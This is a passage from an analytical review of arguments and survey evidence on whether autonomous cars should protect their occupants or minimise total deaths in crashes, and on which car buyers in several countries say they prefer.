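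Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, set out Gogoll and Müller's argument. Owners are either selfish or moral, and they choose between maximum protection for the people in their own car and minimum harm overall. Maximum protection is better for the individual whatever others choose, so the selfish owners choose it. Most of the moral owners are willing to risk their lives for the greater good, but not to be exploited by people who won't do the same. As they see selfish settings spread, they switch, until everyone has maximum protection and a higher risk of death. Even the selfish owners would have preferred a rule that bound everyone. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should impose one, most simply as an industry standard that binds manufacturers.

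*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the article, reproduces its numerical example of three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 under selfish settings and 1 under the mandatory setting. These figures follow if one car holds two people, the other holds one, and only one car can be saved. When both cars protect their own occupants, each is equally likely to be lost, so the average is 1.5 deaths. The mandatory setting always sacrifices the car with one person. Someone equally likely to be any of the three therefore has a one in three chance of dying under the mandatory setting, compared with one in two under selfish settings.

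This is a crash between cars, so people who never walk can also benefit from the rule. But the argument depends on everyone being equally likely to be in the fuller car. Someone who always drives alone is in the sacrificed car every time such a crash happens, and would do better with selfish settings and even odds. Hübner and White compare this reasoning to that of the economist John Harsanyi, who asked what distribution a rational person would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in any of N positions. Because each position has probability 1/N, that person's expected utility equals the average utility across positions, so a self-interested person would choose the distribution with the highest average.

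Harsanyi made equal chances a moral requirement so that the choice would be fair. Hübner and White read Gogoll and Müller as claiming that people do in fact have equal chances, because they can't foresee their accidents. That is doubtful, since people know whether they usually drive alone and how much they walk. Gogoll and Müller could follow Harsanyi and tell people to ignore what they know, but then their argument would rely on fairness, when it was supposed to need only self-interest.

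The prediction that selfish settings will take over is also theoretical. In experiments by de Melo and colleagues, other owners' choices influenced people, but many kept setting their cars to hit the wall when the others didn't.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both the personal and the mandatory setting. He argues that an owner who programs a car to sacrifice anyone else treats other people merely as means, and that a state which prescribes the choice does the same while also taking a grave moral decision away from the individual. His alternative is a car with no rule for choosing between lives. This seems unlikely to avoid the payoff problem, because what the car does in a crash still affects who dies. If it brakes and stays in its lane in the passenger-sacrifice scenario, it kills the ten pedestrians, just as a self-protective car would.

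### Agreement before anyone knows their role

According to a related argument, minimising casualties wrongs nobody, not even the person who dies. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin examine programs that weigh potential victims against each other to reduce the number and severity of injuries. When the program is written, nobody knows whether they will be a passenger or a pedestrian in a future crash. A rule that minimises casualties therefore lowers each person's risk, which gives each a reason to accept it. The eventual victim is worse off under the rule when the crash happens but had benefited from it until then. This is supposed to answer the objection that the car used them as a mere means to save others.

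The argument holds in the worked example because the rule cuts everyone's risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million. It fails for someone who never walks, because that person can foresee being worse off. The article discusses increased risk for particular groups as a problem, along with fairness and bad incentives. Even where the argument holds, it establishes only the second condition for a social dilemma. Someone can sincerely agree that it would be in their interest for all cars to be utilitarian and still buy a self-protective one, because agreeing doesn't remove the advantage of buying it.

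Not knowing one's role doesn't settle which rule to choose, either. Nyholm describes a proposal by Derek Leben, who follows the philosopher John Rawls in asking what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance" about their position. Leben's answer is to protect whoever would be worst off. Suppose that swerving gives the passenger a 60% chance of dying, while staying on course gives each of ten pedestrians a 50% chance. Leben's rule favours staying on course, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 50% rather than 60%. A rule of minimising casualties favours swerving, because the expected number of deaths is then 0.6 rather than 5. Geoff Keeling disputes that Leben's rule is the rational one to choose. Experimenters have put people in something like the position behind the veil to see what they prefer.

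Hübner and White's main objection is that the reasoning would also justify the "survival lottery" imagined by the philosopher John Harris, in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save two or more patients. The lottery raises everyone's chance of survival, so everyone has a reason to agree to it in advance, yet most people find it abhorrent. Hübner and White conclude that a car may minimise harm among people already involved in a crash but should not do so by harming uninvolved people, such as someone sitting in a roadside café.

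That is a strong objection to a car that swerves into a passer-by, but it is less clear how it applies to the passenger. Hübner and White offer two definitions of the uninvolved. The first covers people who would be unharmed if the car took no action. Under this definition, the passenger of a car heading towards ten pedestrians is uninvolved, and swerving into the barrier would be wrong. The second covers people who never accepted the risks of traffic, which makes the passenger involved, so the utilitarian car may sacrifice them. The second definition seems to fit the case better, since the passenger chose to travel in the car that is endangering the pedestrians.

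Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) have since argued, in *Ethical Non-comparability*, that each person's right to life rules out weighing lives against one another, however many others would benefit. They describe a case in which six people walk into the road without looking and the car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its occupant or a pedestrian on the pavement. They think it would be unfair for a program that only minimises injuries to harm a careful person because six others were careless. They also worry that if cars steered towards the most protective vehicle in an unavoidable crash, people might buy less protective ones.

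The unfairness is real, but it doesn't show that the rule is against anyone's interest in advance, unless they know they are more careful than most people. Incentives could be a more serious objection, because the example assumes that forced choices are equally common under both rules. If pedestrians became careless once they knew that cars would sacrifice passengers for them, such crashes would become more frequent. In the example, the utilitarian rule would stop saving lives if these crashes became ten times as frequent, but with two pedestrians per crash, it would stop saving lives if they became twice as frequent.

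Nyholm has a more basic objection to arguments of this kind, including Gogoll and Müller's. He thinks it is a mistake to set moral values aside and ask what self-interested people would agree to, because after a fatal crash people will want to know which moral principle justified what the car did.

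## Repeat surveys in other countries

The clear US preference for the self-protective car came from probably fewer than a hundred people, who imagined riding with a relative. Researchers have since put similar questions to people in Japan, China, Britain and South Korea. Some of these surveys also report how many respondents preferred each car, which the text of the *Science* article by Bonnefon and colleagues does not.

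Those counts matter for step 3 of the inference, which is about what individual buyers pick. One car can have the higher average rating because nearly everyone slightly prefers it, or because buyers are split almost evenly into two opposed groups. Sellers might drop the less popular car in the first case, but they have customers for both in the second.

### Two camps in Japan

*Causes of Social Dilemma* (Morita and Managi, 2019) reports by far the largest repeat. In 2016 a survey company put a Japanese version of the Study 3 scenario to about 18,000 people. In this version the car is on a bridge, and swerving sends it into the river. Ten pedestrians are in its path even when the respondent rides with a co-worker, acquaintance or family member, whereas the US version has twenty in those cases. Morita and Managi analysed the 14,829 respondents who had at least some intention of buying an AV.

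On a scale from 0 (staying on course is more moral) to 100 (swerving is more moral), the average answer was 59.4. The average likelihood of buying was 38.8 out of 100 for the utilitarian car, about 21 points below the moral rating, and 41.9 for the self-protective car. Since respondents were only about 3 points more likely to buy the self-protective car, most of the 21-point gap must come from something other than a wish for protection, such as doubts about autonomous vehicles in general.

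When each respondent's two purchase ratings are compared, 36.7% rated the self-protective car higher, 32.3% rated the utilitarian car higher, 13.7% gave both the same rating above zero, and 17.3% gave both zero. Nearly two thirds of respondents did not prefer the self-protective car. If everyone with a preference bought accordingly, 53% of the cars sold would be self-protective and 47% utilitarian. That looks like a nearly even split, although Morita and Managi conclude that the social dilemma will occur in Japan as well as in the US and warn that immoral cars could fill the market.

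The 3-point difference in averages is a poor guide to what any one person wants. The difference between a respondent's two ratings had a standard deviation of about 45 points, so many people strongly preferred one car and many strongly preferred the other. The averages also seem to leave out everyone who rated the cars equally. Morita and Managi's breakdown of respondents by age adds up to 10,234 people, the number who preferred one car to the other. If the averages cover only those people, the difference across the whole sample is closer to 2 points than 3.

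Respondents usually preferred to buy the car that matched their moral opinion. The five-step inference depends on people who thought the utilitarian car more moral but still wanted the self-protective one. There were 2,489 of them, about one respondent in six. Almost as many, 2,300, preferred the self-protective car and thought that staying on course was more moral, so they would be buying what they approve of. Among respondents who thought swerving more moral and preferred one of the cars, 61% preferred the utilitarian car.

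The Japanese answers also support Kahl's tentative reading that lone riders slightly prefer the utilitarian car. Morita and Managi surveyed a much larger group, and their regression, which estimates how much each circumstance shifts the ratings, implies that lone riders rated the utilitarian car at about 42 and the self-protective car at about 40.

Adding a companion reversed the order. The self-protective car then scored higher, by about 42 to 39 with one kind of companion and about 44 to 35 with the other. The larger shift is for co-workers in the regression table but for family members in the text and the worked predictions, so the table's labels may be swapped. Either way, people who had only themselves to protect slightly preferred the car that would kill them. Companions also lowered the moral rating of swerving, so Morita and Managi don't think companions create the dilemma.

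The preference for the self-protective car was much weaker among older respondents. The model predicts that, with a family member aboard, a 20-year-old would rate the self-protective car about 21 points above the utilitarian one, while a 69-year-old would rate it only about 1 point higher. The US samples were young. If age has the same effect among Americans, an older US sample would have shown a weaker preference for the self-protective car.

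The survey excluded people with no intention of buying an AV, which makes sense for a sales forecast but means the results don't describe the Japanese public as a whole. Those people would presumably have rated both cars low, making the average difference smaller still. Even the people who remained were not eager to buy. In Morita and Managi's 2020 article *Autonomous vehicles: Willingness to pay and the social dilemma*, Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for autonomous driving was below US estimates and too low for AVs to win a meaningful share of the market.

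### Trust and the self-protective car

Morita and Managi also asked what would happen to accidents if all cars drove themselves, on a scale from 0 (a great increase) to 100 (a great decrease), and used the answer as a measure of trust in AVs. As trust rises from 0 to 100, the predicted moral rating of swerving rises from 50.7 to 55.5, but the self-protective car's lead in the purchase ratings also grows, from almost nothing to about 14 points. Nearly all of that growth reflects more interest in the self-protective car, as interest in the utilitarian car barely changes.

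Morita and Managi offer two explanations. People who trust AVs may expect them to follow their programs accurately, and so be more certain that a utilitarian car would sacrifice them. Or people who trust AVs may expect accidents to be so rare that a self-protective car would hardly ever harm anyone, which makes owning one acceptable.

Neither is fully convincing. If accidents are rare, a utilitarian car will hardly ever kill its owner, so rarity should make that car more acceptable too. The question was about the number of accidents, not whether a car does what its makers programmed it to do. Someone could expect far fewer crashes simply because computers don't drink or fall asleep.

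Morita and Managi also suggest that the dilemma may last until accidents reach zero, and they see their result as evidence against a 2017 proposal by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan to reassure buyers by stressing how much safer AVs would make them overall. A comparison between trusting and distrustful people at a single moment is weak evidence for these claims, because it doesn't show how the same person's preference would change as cars improved. Trust, age, companions and the other characteristics in the model also account together for only about 7% of the variation in which car people preferred.

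### Stronger support in China

Survey respondents in China favoured the self-protective car more clearly. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles?*, asked 580 people about self-protective and utilitarian cars. Respondents saw greater benefits in the self-protective car, were more willing to use it and would pay a larger premium for it. This survey is the best match outside the US for step 3.

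The survey fits step 1 poorly, though. Respondents judged the two cars' behavior about equally right, and they judged the decision to adopt each car about equally right too. The result therefore supports the forecast that self-protective cars will be on the roads, but gives little reason to call this a dilemma. A conference summary of the survey, *Public Responses to Selfish and Utilitarian Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, 2021), concludes that self-protective cars seem more socially acceptable to deploy. Respondents had little intention of adopting either car, and Liu and Liu think this reluctance is probably a more pressing problem than what the cars do in rare crashes.

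Passenger protection also mattered in an experiment on robotaxis, driverless cars that people hail like taxis. *Will Customers’ Understanding of the Trolley Dilemma Hinder Their Adoption of Robotaxi?* (2024) reports that researchers randomly split 299 people in China into two groups. They told one group that many robotaxi companies had agreed on a program that would sometimes sacrifice passengers to save a much larger number of pedestrians, and the other that the companies had agreed to put passengers first in every case. Intention to use robotaxis was 1.37 points higher on a seven-point scale in the passenger-first group. Since the overall average was 4.73, the two groups must have averaged roughly 4 and 5.4.

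That is a big effect, and a contrast between two cars can't have prompted it, since each respondent read about only one rule. However, just before giving their intentions, respondents had to confirm in a short quiz what the rule meant for passengers, and a real passenger gets no such reminder. Every group was told a rule, so it is unclear whether the promise of protection attracted people or the prospect of sacrifice put them off. Those who faced possible sacrifice were still about neutral on average.

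*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) appears at first to contradict these results. Sui asked 460 people in China about a car whose brakes have failed, with one passenger inside and five pedestrians ahead. For each of four programs, respondents said whether they would design a car that way, whether they would buy it, and how morally acceptable it was. The "egoist" program sacrifices the pedestrians to protect the owner. The "Rawlsian" program minimises the highest risk of death that anyone faces, as in Leben's proposal.

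| Program | Would design it | Would buy it | Moral acceptability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 56% | 44% | 4.0 |
| Rawlsian | 58% | 56% | 4.3 |
| Egoist | 39% | 42% | 3.5 |
| Hybrid | 84% | 77% | 5.0 |

Well over half of the respondents would not buy the egoist car, and about as many rejected the utilitarian one. Sui infers that a manufacturer of egoist cars would face rejection by customers as well as moral criticism. When respondents had to choose one program to buy, 69% picked the hybrid, which Sui presents as a balance between self-preservation and the common good.

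The hybrid car puts its passenger first whenever the passenger's life is at stake, and saves the greater number only when all the possible victims are pedestrians. In the passenger-sacrifice scenario, it kills the five, as the egoist car does. More than three quarters of respondents were willing to buy the hybrid, and they also rated it the most acceptable of the four.

Sui's results therefore support self-protective buying more strongly than the rejection of the egoist car suggests. People seem to dislike a car whose only stated principle is its owner's safety, but to accept the same protection from a car that is otherwise considerate. They may also have taken "combined strategy" to mean that the car would sometimes sacrifice the passenger. The survey always presented the hybrid last, after three less popular programs, which may have made it more appealing. The utilitarian program in this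 survey could kill either the owner or a pedestrian, so some people who refused it may have been objecting to the pedestrian's death.

### More programs, and a price

The results change again when respondents can choose a car that puts pedestrians first. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. It asked them to imagine that in ten years AVs would be safer than ordinary cars and cost the same, and to pick the program they would want in their own car. In Britain, 46% chose to save the most people and 23% chose to save the occupants. In Japan, 57% chose to save pedestrians, 25% to save the most people and 16% to save the occupants.

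These answers were close to what the same respondents thought all cars should do. In Britain, 55% wanted every car to save the most people, about 10 points more than wanted this in a car they would buy themselves. Few wanted to buy the self-protective car. Unlike the American question, this one asked respondents to choose a general policy for a car, without first describing a crash that would kill them.

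Takaguchi and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine a young family member who would often ride in the car. The share choosing to save the occupants rose to 57% in Britain and 40% in Japan. When the young relative would often be a pedestrian instead, half of the British respondents and 74% of the Japanese chose to save pedestrians. Concern for a child can evidently make a parent want either a self-protective car or one that would sacrifice its owner, depending on whether the child is in the car or on the street.

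The researchers also asked how likely people were to buy an AV if every AV had the same program. This question comes close to testing a compulsory self-protective car, which Study 6 of the US surveys did not include. On a seven-point scale, British willingness to buy fell from 5.1 to 4.1 whether all cars saved the most people or all cars saved their occupants. In Japan it fell from 5.7 to 4.2 if all cars saved the most people, to 4.1 if they saved their occupants, and to 4.8 if they saved pedestrians.

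A uniform rule put people off even when it protected them, which suggests that fear of being sacrificed did not cause all of the drop in the American survey. The comparison is imperfect because Takaguchi and colleagues didn't mention government. Their respondents also gave their starting figure before reading the descriptions of the programs, so thinking about fatal crashes may have caused some of the fall. The researchers conclude that more people would buy AVs if owners could choose the setting, and that this could save more lives than requiring every car to minimise deaths.

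At the end of the survey, respondents chose repeatedly between two cars with different programs and prices, from £15,000 to £23,000. On average, British respondents would have wanted a discount of about £3,170 to take the self-protective car instead of the utilitarian one, and Japanese respondents a discount of about £6,470. Individuals differed widely, and about a third of each sample leaned toward the self-protective program.

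These sums are hard to take literally. In the researchers' model, 25 British respondents would have paid up to £40,000 extra for a car that saves the most people over one that always saves pedestrians, which is more than any car in the experiment cost. In the previous section's worked example, the whole risk at issue was worth about a dollar a year to the owner. Respondents willing to pay thousands of pounds over it were probably responding to the principle or badly overestimating how often such crashes happen, and the money was hypothetical.

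In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 South Koreans to choose between AVs that differed in five ways: whom the car protects, who is responsible for an accident, the yearly chance of an accident, whether the algorithm is personalised, and the price. Whether the car protected its driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on people's choices. People found a car much more attractive if it had a lower chance of an accident, or if the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver.

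Kim and colleagues found that men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to want the driver protected. As in Japan, opposite preferences may largely have cancelled out, leaving an average effect near zero. Still, this study is closer to how people buy cars than any survey that asks about the crash rule alone, and the rule mattered less to respondents than ordinary concerns about safety and blame.

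### No direct replication, and little from riders

Nobody appears to have published a preregistered direct replication of the US purchase results, in which researchers ask the same questions and fix their analysis before collecting data. Morita and Managi come closest, but they moved the scenario to a bridge, changed the number of pedestrians for accompanied riders and limited the sample to potential buyers. Differences between their results and the American ones could come from any of these changes or from the country.

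Other surveys cover what cars should do, but not which cars people would buy. Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, gave a roughly representative sample of 1,317 Swedes dilemmas with one to five people on each side and told them to answer as impartial spectators. When everyone involved was an adult and nobody was to blame, 78% of the choices sacrificed the passengers. More than half of the respondents in this group sacrificed the passengers every time, regardless of how many people were on each side. This is solid evidence that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers, but many of these respondents were evidently protecting pedestrians rather than trying to save the most lives. Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly asked Australians for the most acceptable outcome in six dilemmas.

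Surveys of people who have ridden in driverless taxis would be especially useful, because riders don't have to imagine what the service is like. There are now many such riders. According to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), the Chinese service Apollo Go alone had provided 17 million rides by November 2025. Cai and Wang (2025) collected 336 responses in Wuhan, where the service operates at scale, but their survey focused on the features of the service. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking experienced riders which crash rule they want. In the Chinese robotaxi experiment, 16% of respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, when a human driver still sat in the car as a backup.

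The table covers the surveys outside the US that measured willingness to buy or use the cars.

| Survey | Country | Sample | Measure | Direction of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morita and Managi | Japan | 14,829 potential AV buyers | Likelihood of buying each car | Self-protective slightly ahead, 37% to 32% |
| Liu and Liu | China | 580 | Intention to use, and premium people would pay | Self-protective ahead |
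| *Will Customers’ Understanding of the Trolley Dilemma Hinder Their Adoption of Robotaxi?* | China | 299 | Intention to use robotaxis under one rule | Self-protective well ahead |
| Sui | China | 460 | Would buy, yes or no | Egoist and utilitarian about level; hybrid, which also protects the passenger, far ahead |
| Takaguchi and colleagues | Britain | 186 | Preferred program for own car | Utilitarian ahead; self-protective ahead if a young relative often rides |
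| Takaguchi and colleagues | Japan | 346 | Preferred program for own car | Pedestrian-first ahead; self-protective last of the three main programs |
| Kim and colleagues | South Korea | 1,032 | Choices between AVs with five varying features | No significant effect of whom the car protects |

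## Experiments that change the viewpoint or the risk

Most of the surveys so far put the respondent inside the car and made somebody's death certain. But car owners also spend time on foot, and hardly any of them will ever be in a crash like the one in the scenario. Several groups of researchers have changed either the respondent's viewpoint or the certainty of death to see whether people still prefer the self-protective car.

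### Passenger, pedestrian or either

In a 2017 commentary on the *Science* article, Martin, Kusev and colleagues argued that Bonnefon and colleagues had given respondents only half of the relevant information. Someone who imagines riding in a self-protective car can see how its program benefits them, but may not think about the danger they would face as a pedestrian from other people's self-protective cars. The idea came from earlier work on trolley cases, in which people chose to save the greater number more often when they had a full description of each option and its consequences.

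The commentary contained no data, but three online experiments with 300 people each followed in 2021. Martin and colleagues gave half of the participants a text close to the original scenario, seen from the passenger's seat. The other half read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In two of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the person at risk was the participant or a stranger. Everyone rated how moral each program was and divided an imaginary £50,000 between a utilitarian car, which swerves, and a self-protective car, which stays on course. The table shows how much more they gave the utilitarian car.

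| Person at risk | Possible roles | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Passenger only | −£10,040 | −£5,973 |
| A stranger | Passenger only | £10,640 | £11,307 |
| The participant | Passenger or pedestrian | £30,027 | £28,360 |
| A stranger | Passenger or pedestrian | £32,813 | £30,813 |

A difference of −£10,040 means the average participant put about £20,000 on the utilitarian car and £30,000 on the self-protective one. A difference of £30,027 means about £40,000 on the utilitarian car and £10,000 on the self-protective one. A few extra words in the scenario therefore turned a moderate preference for the self-protective car into a strong preference for the utilitarian one.

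The top row is useful evidence for step 3 of the inference because these participants imagined riding alone. In the American and Japanese surveys, lone riders seemed if anything to lean slightly towards the utilitarian car. The preference here is not very firm. Individual answers in the repeat had a standard deviation of about £31,700, and the group appears to have had 75 people, so an average of −£5,973 could easily come from a population with no preference. But the two experiments together put the self-protective car ahead by about £8,000 out of £50,000.

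The difference between the top two rows is more informative. Participants' willingness to pay favoured the utilitarian car by about £20,700 more when the passenger was a stranger than when they were the passenger themselves, and by about £17,300 more in the repeat. Their moral ratings did not detectably differ between the two cases. This is the pattern Bonnefon and colleagues had in mind, and it is clearer here than in their own data.

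Participants had to spend the whole £50,000, so these figures can't show whether anyone wanted either car. In the third experiment, Martin and colleagues therefore asked how willing people were to buy and to ride in each car, on ten-point scales. Half the participants imagined a family member with them, and the researchers doubled the number of pedestrians to twenty, as in the American survey. With only the passenger's side in view, the self-protective car led by 1.1 points on willingness to buy. With both sides in view, the utilitarian car led by 2.9 points. The answers about riding were almost the same.

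Imagining a family member in the car made no detectable difference to willingness to buy, unlike in the American and Japanese surveys, but it did change moral judgements. Participants who saw only the passenger's side and imagined a relative aboard rated the self-protective car as more moral by 1.2 points. People who judge this way would be buying a car they approve of, so they don't fit step 1 of the inference.

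Martin and colleagues conclude that showing people both sides eliminated the inconsistency between their moral judgements and their willingness to buy. This is true in the sense that the utilitarian car scored higher on both measures. But the third experiment used similar scales for the two, so we can check the size of the gap between them. The averages below combine people who imagined riding alone with people who imagined a relative aboard.

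| Possible roles | Utilitarian car's lead on morality | Its lead on willingness to buy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger only | 0.0 | −1.1 | about 1.0 |
| Passenger or pedestrian | 4.1 | 2.9 | about 1.2 |

Both leads rose by about four points, so the gap between them barely changed. People who saw both sides still liked the utilitarian car less as a purchase than as a moral choice, but they liked it so much more overall that they preferred it even as a purchase.

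Martin and colleagues also argue that participants' moral judgements informed their purchases. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect runs through another. For participants who imagined themselves in the crash, roughly a third to a half of viewpoint's effect on purchases ran through the moral ratings. However, participants answered all the questions in one sitting, in random order, so the analysis can't establish that the moral judgement came first. Some may have chosen a car first and then rated it as moral.

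### A buyer knows which car they will sit in

We can't infer from the £30,027 that better-informed buyers would choose utilitarian cars, because buyers know which car they will sit in. When owners go for a walk, nearly all the cars that endanger them belong to other people. Switching to a utilitarian car doesn't change those cars, so it makes the owner no safer on foot.

Martin and colleagues' scenario removes that separation. It has only one car, and the participant may be inside it or in front of it. Choosing the utilitarian program might therefore save the participant's own life, which a buyer cannot expect from their own car. The scenario is closer to a vote on a rule for every car, and someone who votes for the utilitarian rule may still buy a self-protective car if no rule passes.

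The reminder might still affect real purchases for moral reasons, since a person who has just imagined standing in front of the car may find it harder to buy one that would run people over. But it gives most buyers no selfish reason to change their minds. The few exceptions are buyers whose own car could endanger their household as pedestrians, such as parents whose children play near it.

It is also unclear what odds participants assumed. Martin and colleagues describe the scenario as giving even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, but its text mentions one passenger and ten pedestrians and states no odds. A participant who assumed an equal chance of being any of the eleven people would expect a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car swerved and a 10 in 11 chance if it stayed on course, so a selfish person would choose swerving. With a 50% chance of being the passenger, the risk of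 death is 50% either way, and a selfish person would have no reason to prefer one program. But self-interest is probably not the whole explanation, because participants who read about a stranger had nothing at stake and gave nearly the same answers.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) stated the odds explicitly. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, they had people first consider a dilemma as somebody who might turn out to be any of those affected. The car version involved ten people, so a participant would have a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The participant's chance of dying would be 1 in 10 if the law required the car to swerve and 9 in 10 if the law required it to stay on course.

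Martin and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues told participants to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective" and then gave them odds that made the utilitarian answer the safe one. That description of the exercise is fair, but Huang and colleagues mainly studied what participants decided afterwards. People who had done the exercise made more utilitarian choices in a later policy question about AVs, a medical dilemma and a real donation to one of two charities. According to Huang and colleagues, the effect does not come from practice with probabilities, ordinary perspective-taking or anchoring, in which a first answer pulls later ones towards it.

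This is good evidence that thinking impartially can change people's moral and political views, but weaker evidence about what they would buy. The car question was about policy, and although the donation involved real money, it was a choice between two charities and didn't set the participant's own interest against anyone else's. The result is most relevant to the American finding that people would not support a law requiring the sacrifice. Some of that opposition might soften if people thought about the law before thinking about themselves as passengers.

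In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) told Italian participants progressively more about their position in a crash, from almost nothing to their exact role. Participants were offered a utilitarian program, one that protects whoever would be worst off, and one that does neither. They were less utilitarian when they were personally involved. Reasoning behind the veil affected their moral judgements, but the effect appeared to depend on the order in which they learned the facts. Whether the preference for self-protection softens may therefore depend on that order too, and a car buyer starts out knowing their role.

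Martin and colleagues recommend that manufacturers show both perspectives in their safety information, which they think would make utilitarian cars more attractive. A company that sells utilitarian cars might well do this, but one that sells self-protective cars would have a strong incentive to show only the view from inside the car, making its advertising resemble the original survey. The size of the effect suggests that demand for either car could depend a good deal on which perspectives buyers are shown.

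### Self-protection on foot

If self-protection explains the answers of people who imagine being the passenger, people who imagine being the pedestrian should favor the pedestrian. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, using seven experiments with pictures of a car that must kill either its passengers or people crossing the road. The first experiment involved one passenger and one pedestrian, and the analysis covered 609 Americans. The car should kill the pedestrian according to 32% of those who imagined being the passenger and 23% of those who imagined being the pedestrian.

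The difference is in the expected direction, but both figures are low. Two thirds of the people who imagined being the passenger chose to die to save a single pedestrian, although the utilitarian rule gives no reason to trade one life for another. In Study 2 of the American surveys, only 23% approved of sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian.

The most likely explanation is that Frank and colleagues' pedestrian was walking on a crossing, while the pedestrians in the survey suddenly appeared on a main road. In a laboratory experiment in Denmark, Frank and colleagues varied whether pedestrians were crossing against a red light. When they were, the odds that participants would sacrifice them were 3.6 times as high. Moving participants from the pedestrian's viewpoint to the passenger's multiplied those odds by 2.9. Fault therefore mattered at least as much as whose life was at stake,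 and the original scenario left respondents to guess who was at fault. An earlier online version of the traffic-light test had given the opposite result, apparently because some participants thought the red light was for the car.

In another experiment, participants imagined being a passenger in either the front or the back of a self-driving car. Only 18% of those in the front would sacrifice the pedestrian to save themselves, compared with 45% of those in the back. Frank and colleagues suggest that people hold whoever sits in the usual driver's place partly responsible, even without a steering wheel. If so, some of the willingness to sacrifice the passenger carries over from ordinary driving and may fade as people get used to being driven.

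Frank and colleagues also varied how long people had to decide. In the first experiment, 22% of participants with about five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 37% of those with half a minute. Among participants with half a minute who imagined being the passenger, 42% did. People usually take weeks to choose a car, so the slower answers, which favor the passenger somewhat more, are the better guide to what they would buy.

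The software did not enforce the time limits, so Frank and colleagues excluded people who answered too slowly in the hurried group or too quickly in the unhurried one. These exclusions removed about a quarter of the first sample and may have left groups that differed in more than time pressure. When the researchers pooled their online experiments, viewpoint made no significant difference among unhurried participants. Viewpoint did make a significant difference in the Danish laboratory, where unhurried participants sacrificed the pedestrians in 58% of their decisions as passengers and 43% as pedestrians. But each of the 128 participants there answered from every viewpoint in turn, which may have encouraged them to give different answers.

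*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) shows more clearly how self-protection changes with the number of lives at stake. In four online experiments in Germany, 1,390 people each imagined being either a passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker and chose whom the car should sacrifice. The crash threatened one passenger and up to ten pedestrians in two of the experiments, and one pedestrian and up to ten passengers in the other two.

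People favoured their own side in all four experiments. Those who imagined being the passenger were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and a difference remained even when ten pedestrians would otherwise die. But most of them chose to die if it would save two or more pedestrians. Most participants who imagined being the lone pedestrian were also willing to die for a group of passengers. Participants chose as if their own lives had extra weight, but enough other lives could outweigh it.

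Mayer and colleagues asked how the car should act, so their results complicate step 1 slightly. In the American surveys and in Martin and colleagues' first two experiments, moral ratings did not detectably differ between people who imagined themselves in the car and people who imagined a stranger there. In Mayer and colleagues' study, passengers and onlookers clearly disagreed about what was right. Each participant made about sixteen choices, which makes small differences easier to detect. Step 1 still holds, because most passengers agreed with the onlookers when several lives were at stake, but people's moral views are more self-interested than the earlier ratings suggested.

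### Whether people were trying to look good

All of these answers could overstate people's willingness to sacrifice themselves, because it is embarrassing to say that a car should kill five people to save you. Mayer and colleagues tested for this in a fifth experiment, in which 1,380 people imagined being a pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. Of those asked directly whether the car should sacrifice the passengers to save them, 41.0% said it should.

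The others read the same statement alongside a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and said only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither. This kept each person's opinion secret, but the researchers could still calculate the share of the whole group who want the car to save them, because about 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months. If that share is *s*, the share who answer "both or neither" should be 0.158*s* + 0.842(1 − *s*). For example, if about 57% of people answer "both or neither", then about 40% want the car to save them.

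The estimate from the secret answers was 40.1%, almost the same as the 41.0% who said so openly. The same kind of questioning can reveal large differences on other topics. In a study early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 94.5% of people said directly that they washed their hands properly, but the indirect estimate was 78.1%.

This makes it unlikely that the wish to impress explains most of the self-sacrifice. The comparison could have missed a small effect, since its margin of error is six or seven points. It also covers only people who imagined being the pedestrian, and only the question of what the car should do. Someone can answer that honestly and still give an answer that makes them look good when asked which car they would buy. A secret question about purchases would test step 3 more directly and would be easy to run.

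### Small risks in place of certain death

The original scenario is also unrealistic because swerving is certain to kill the passenger. De Melo and colleagues varied the chance of injury when people programmed a car themselves. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the unavoidable crash with ordinary driving. A representative sample of 1,807 German adults aged up to 69 saw an AV travelling between two other vehicles and moved it left or right to where they thought it should drive.

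A collision was very unlikely wherever they put the AV, but would kill everyone in both vehicles. Moving closer to one neighbour made a collision with that neighbour more likely. The middle position had the lowest total risk and was therefore the safest for anyone inside the AV. Such decisions arise constantly in real driving. Krügel and Uhl cite a 2014 Google patent for adjusting a car's position within its lane, which could protect either the car itself or more vulnerable road users.

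When one neighbouring car had more people in it, participants moved the AV away from it and towards the emptier car. They did this both when the AV was empty and when they imagined riding in it, with no significant difference. People therefore accepted a higher risk to themselves to make a worse accident less likely. They also seem to have understood the risk. When Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back and asked where a passenger in the AV would be safest, 92% correctly chose the middle.

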